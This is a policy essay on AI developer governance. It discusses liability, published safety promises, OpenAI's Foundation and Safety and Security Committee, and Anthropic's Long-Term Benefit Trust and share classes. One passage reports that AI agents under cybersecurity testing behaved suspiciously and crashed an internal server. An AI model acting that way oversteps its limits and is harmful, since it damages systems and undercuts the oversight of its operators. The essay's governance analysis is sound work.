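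Liability can still help indirectly, because some safeguards reduce both kinds of harm. Monitoring that stops an agent from hacking a company might also stop one from doing something much worse. Liability does less to improve safeguards against biological weapons, since insurers may have few small accidents to learn from before a very large one. For those risks, a rule that applies before any harm occurs looks more promising than compensation afterwards.

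### Whether lawsuits teach companies to promise less

If courts penalise companies for breaking published promises, the companies' lawyers will want fewer and vaguer promises. OpenAI responded to the ambiguity in its own rule by saying that future versions would state the narrower meaning. The advocacy groups' complaint also quotes executives' past warnings about AI against them, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Other executives may decide to keep such estimates to themselves.

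How much a company gains by promising less depends on the law that a plaintiff uses:

| Legal claim | Main question | Would deleting the promise first help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of SB 53's duty to follow the SDF | Did the developer follow its current rules? | Yes |
| Misleading statements | Did it mislead the public? | Yes for later conduct, but not for earlier statements |
| Negligence | Did it take reasonable care? | Only a little |
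| Public nuisance | Did it unreasonably interfere with public rights? | Only a little |

The objection is therefore strong against a system that relies on SB 53 alone. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described that law as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer that expects negligence and nuisance claims gains much less from an empty SDF, because it still has to defend its conduct.

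The public is also better off without some promises, such as a company's claim that it monitors its experimental models when it doesn't. The public loses more when a company drops an ambitious goal it might have met, such as Anthropic's target for finding jailbreaks.

Attorneys general could protect such goals by announcing which kinds of cases they intend to bring. They could focus on false claims about existing safeguards and on serious incidents that companies conceal, and not sue companies that miss a difficult target and promptly say so. Developers would then have less reason to avoid ambitious goals, but would still have to be careful about telling the public that their agents were under control.

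## Boards, trusts and charitable control at OpenAI and Anthropic

In principle, a board is the fastest and best-informed check on a developer that wants to loosen its SDF. Directors can act before a release, whereas a lawsuit usually begins after the damage. They can also ask for documents without a subpoena, and the chief executive answers to them.

A board's ability to bind managers depends less on the company's stated mission than on who can appoint and remove directors, what directors can veto and what information they receive. If a chief executive wants to drop a promise of outside testing, a director who thinks this betrays the mission can't object unless she knows about it, and can't block the change unless it needs the board's vote. She may also keep quiet if the chief executive's allies can replace her.

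### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale.

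Members of the public can't sue to enforce that purpose. Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that would be $30 billion, so a listing would make it far easier for safety-minded shareholders to qualify.

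Such a suit would still be hard to win. Directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A decision to release a profitable model with imperfect safeguards would normally meet that standard. Such suits have been very rare since Delaware created public benefit corporations in 2013.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company didn't think the legal form was enough, because it allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. State attorneys general do, however, supervise charities. OpenAI began as a charity, so two attorneys general had a say when it reorganised.

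### The November 2023 test

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit business. That November, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned within a week, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats.

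Investors couldn't vote to overrule the board. But the company was worth little without its staff, and the board couldn't make them stay. The board had given only a vague public explanation for the dismissal, so employees had little reason to take its side. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon, at a price that depended on the company surviving.

This was one crisis, and the board handled it badly. Directors with a documented case and a successor ready might have won. The episode is also better evidence about firing a popular chief executive than about delaying a product, since few people would resign over a three-week delay to a model. The power to stop a release may be more useful than the power to fire, because a board can use it without risking the whole company.

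Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought the company. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Unilever later sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. An AI developer could similarly try to get around a safety committee by moving a disputed project to another company.

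### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A stake of that size wouldn't normally give the Foundation control, so its control rests on special "Class N" shares, backed by commitments OpenAI made to California and Delaware so that they wouldn't object to the deal.

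The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main terms:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell material assets, or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
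- The SSC belongs to the Foundation and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material reduction in its special rights.

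Delaware obtained similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the state will get advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is unusually strict. In the earlier example, a company brought in about $770 million by skipping four weeks of outside testing. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not. They could still sincerely argue that a delay would work against the mission, because a less careful rival would take the lead and that would be bad for humanity. Competition can therefore still influence the decision.

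The undertakings protect the committee better than they protect the SDF. OpenAI must tell California before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to give notice before rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The SSC's approval right might cover a rewrite, but this depends on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published. The Foundation's board could also give up the Foundation's Class N shares, and California would probably get notice but couldn't veto the decision.

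Still, OpenAI can't drop these undertakings as easily as it can edit a framework. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

### The committee's first year

Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates, said in its November 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result still went against OpenAI's charitable mission but was "a substantial improvement" on the company's first plan. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 undertakings against the public record. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three, including the rule on safety decisions, and rated the other four as partly met, unclear or not yet due.

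The best evidence that the SSC does more than approve whatever managers send it is Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit this May. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

The Hugging Face breach is less encouraging. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the cybersecurity test on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. These were safety decisions, so the mission should have been the only consideration. Nothing public shows whether anyone told the SSC about them at the time. The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but this model was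 still in testing. Its remit also includes model development, so it could have asked for safeguards if it had known.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors, who can hardly follow thousands of agents by themselves. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore insist on staff for the SSC if it lacks them.

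The two boards also overlap almost completely. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only Foundation director who didn't sit on the company's board. OpenAI was required to have a second by late October. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Shared directors know the business well, but when the Foundation's approval is needed, they are mostly reviewing their own decisions.

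The undertakings also require OpenAI to publish its Charter, an older document in which it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to say whether it still stands by this promise and how it would work. OpenAI could avoid ever acting on it by deciding that no rival is safety-conscious enough.

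### Musk v. Altman and the calls to reopen the deal

Kolter was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed in 2024 over the company's turn towards profit. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026).

The verdict covered claims that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, because Musk had missed the deadline. The case therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also suggests that private lawsuits are a poor way to protect such a purpose, since even a plaintiff as rich as Musk did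 not get an answer to that question.

The three weeks of testimony were more useful than the verdict. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, called the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely. But he didn't mention that the Foundation is supposed to have final authority over safety.

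During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian civic groups, asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the deal. It wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the board is independent enough. The coalition cited messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that it said raised serious questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. The verdict didn't settle these allegations.

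Bonta could still challenge the restructuring if he found that OpenAI had withheld material facts, because his promise not to object depended on full disclosure of them and he reserved all his rights. Undoing the restructuring would be very disruptive, so he would more likely use the threat of a challenge to get stronger undertakings. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would strengthen his position because investors dislike uncertainty about who controls a company. His November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the Foundation as a defendant but doesn't by itself reopen the restructuring.

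### Anthropic's Trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic's counterpart to the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors through special Class T shares. Under the original design, the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions.

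By early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, four of which the Trust could fill. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of those four had been empty since May and that the chief executive breaks ties. Suppose Dario Amodei proposed a weaker RSP, and the Trust's directors all opposed it while the others all supported it. A full board would reject it four to three. With one Trust seat empty, the vote would be tied three to three, and Amodei could pass it himself. Nothing indicates that this happened, but by leaving the seat empty, the Trust had gone without a majority for months.

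It has long been unclear how far shareholders can alter the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found instead, from an earlier version of the company's charter, that the Class T shares last until the Trust itself decides to convert them. The pseudonymous writer loops reached a similar view of the September 2026 charter, and concluded that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic hadn't published that agreement, so outsiders had to judge the Trust without its most important document.

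The October filing describes a new structure for the public company, with five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing |
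| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Public investors can't outvote the founders on general matters, even if they all agree. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases as well as any who want slower ones. It also leaves the Trust as the main check on the founders, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. OpenAI's staff overruled its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. On this reading, Anthropic's staff could do something similar by voting with the founders.

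Some way of overruling the Trust is reasonable. The trustees choose their own successors, so a foolish or captured Trust might otherwise stay that way indefinitely. But the founders include the chief executive, and he and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP. An override that needs their support will be least useful when they want weaker rules.

The Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, both hold seats filled by the Trust. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust itself still looks like "a good governance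 body, not an AI safety body".

### Who signs off under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic normally leaves Risk Reports and release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The board must approve changes to the policy.

Anthropic's rules are stricter when a major reason to proceed is that other developers' models make the risk unavoidable anyway. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is one of the better provisions in the policy, because that argument is easy to abuse and hard for outsiders to check.

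The extra approvals may also discourage candour, because a report needs two of them if it concludes that the risk is high but rivals are worse, and none if it concludes that the risk is low. Anthropic's internal experts draft the report, but the two executives give it final approval and would presumably be the first to decide whether the comparison with rivals plays a major role. A reviewer with the unredacted report could help by saying whether the case would hold without that comparison.

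The Trust's veto is also less secure than it looks, because it exists only in the RSP. The board could delete it from the next version after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objected. With all four of the Trust's board seats filled, the directors it appointed could vote against the deletion, but they are free to disagree with the Trust.

Employee reports give the board another source of information. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one person who can receive the reports is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer can go to a director. The board gets a quarterly update that covers even the complaints Anthropic found unsubstantiated.

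### The two structures compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the SDF? | The company, possibly only with the SSC's approval | The board, on a proposal from two executives and after consulting the Trust |
| Who can stop a release? | OpenAI's leadership or the SSC | The two executives, or the board through its general authority; the Trust can withhold approval if rivals' risk is a major reason to proceed |
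| Who sees unredacted evidence? | The company's board; the SSC's chair gets the same information | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees |
| Who can remove the overseers? | The Foundation's board controls the SSC and can remove the company's directors | The Trust can remove its directors; founders and employees can overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's committee has more power over individual releases, and two states have a formal interest in preserving that power. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the business and can see each full Risk Report. I expect OpenAI's arrangement to work better against a single dangerous release, and Anthropic's to work better against a misleading account of the risk.

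Critics can fairly say that both are still internal checks. The overseers owe their duties to the organisation, learn mostly what its staff choose to tell them, and rarely explain their decisions in public. Like the English Parliament's veto over royal borrowing, the arrangement works only if the people holding the veto care about what it protects. OpenAI's undertakings come closest to an outside check, because California can go to court if they are breached. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* says that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement, but doesn't mention anyone who can do so for the public.

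### Making a weaker SDF harder to approve

The easiest improvements are to fill empty seats and publish documents. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the SSC's approval right, disclose the committee's staff and budget, and confirm that the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public. loops calls on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement.

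A supermajority rule would go further. On a full seven-seat Anthropic board, the three directors whom the Trust didn't choose could pass a weaker RSP if one of the Trust's four directors joined them. If passage required five votes, they would need two. If each of the Trust's directors had a 20 percent chance of siding with them, independently of the others, the five-vote rule would reduce the chance of the weaker RSP passing from 59 to 18 percent. Directors persuade one another, so the drop would probably be smaller.

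The same rule would make it harder to replace an outdated test or add a safeguard, so it should apply only to changes that remove a safeguard or weaken what the company must do when a threshold is reached. Someone other than the executives would have to decide which changes qualify, and the Trust is the obvious candidate. The rule would also have to be in the company's charter. If it were only in the RSP, a simple majority could delete it and then weaken the policy.

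Requiring a delay before a weaker framework takes effect would be easier to adopt. Anthropic can currently publish a new RSP on the day it takes effect. If it had to publish a weaker version 60 days earlier, employees, the Trust and outside reviewers could object while the old one still applied. An emergency exception could cover urgent fixes. OpenAI must already give California 21 days' notice of certain transactions, and this requirement could be extended to any weakening of the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those transactions, and could do the same for a new framework.

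A board seat filled by a public authority is the most contentious option. One such director couldn't outvote six others, but would see the evidence and could ask why the company had dropped a safeguard. Directors have to keep company secrets, so this person couldn't freely tell the public what they learned. Governments also buy AI and quarrel politically with the companies that make it, and an official could use the seat to favour a contract or punish a critic. A seat without a vote would reduce that danger. OpenAI already gives Kolter the right to attend its company board's meetings without being a member. A public observer could have the same right, along with permission to report suspected breaches to the attorney general.
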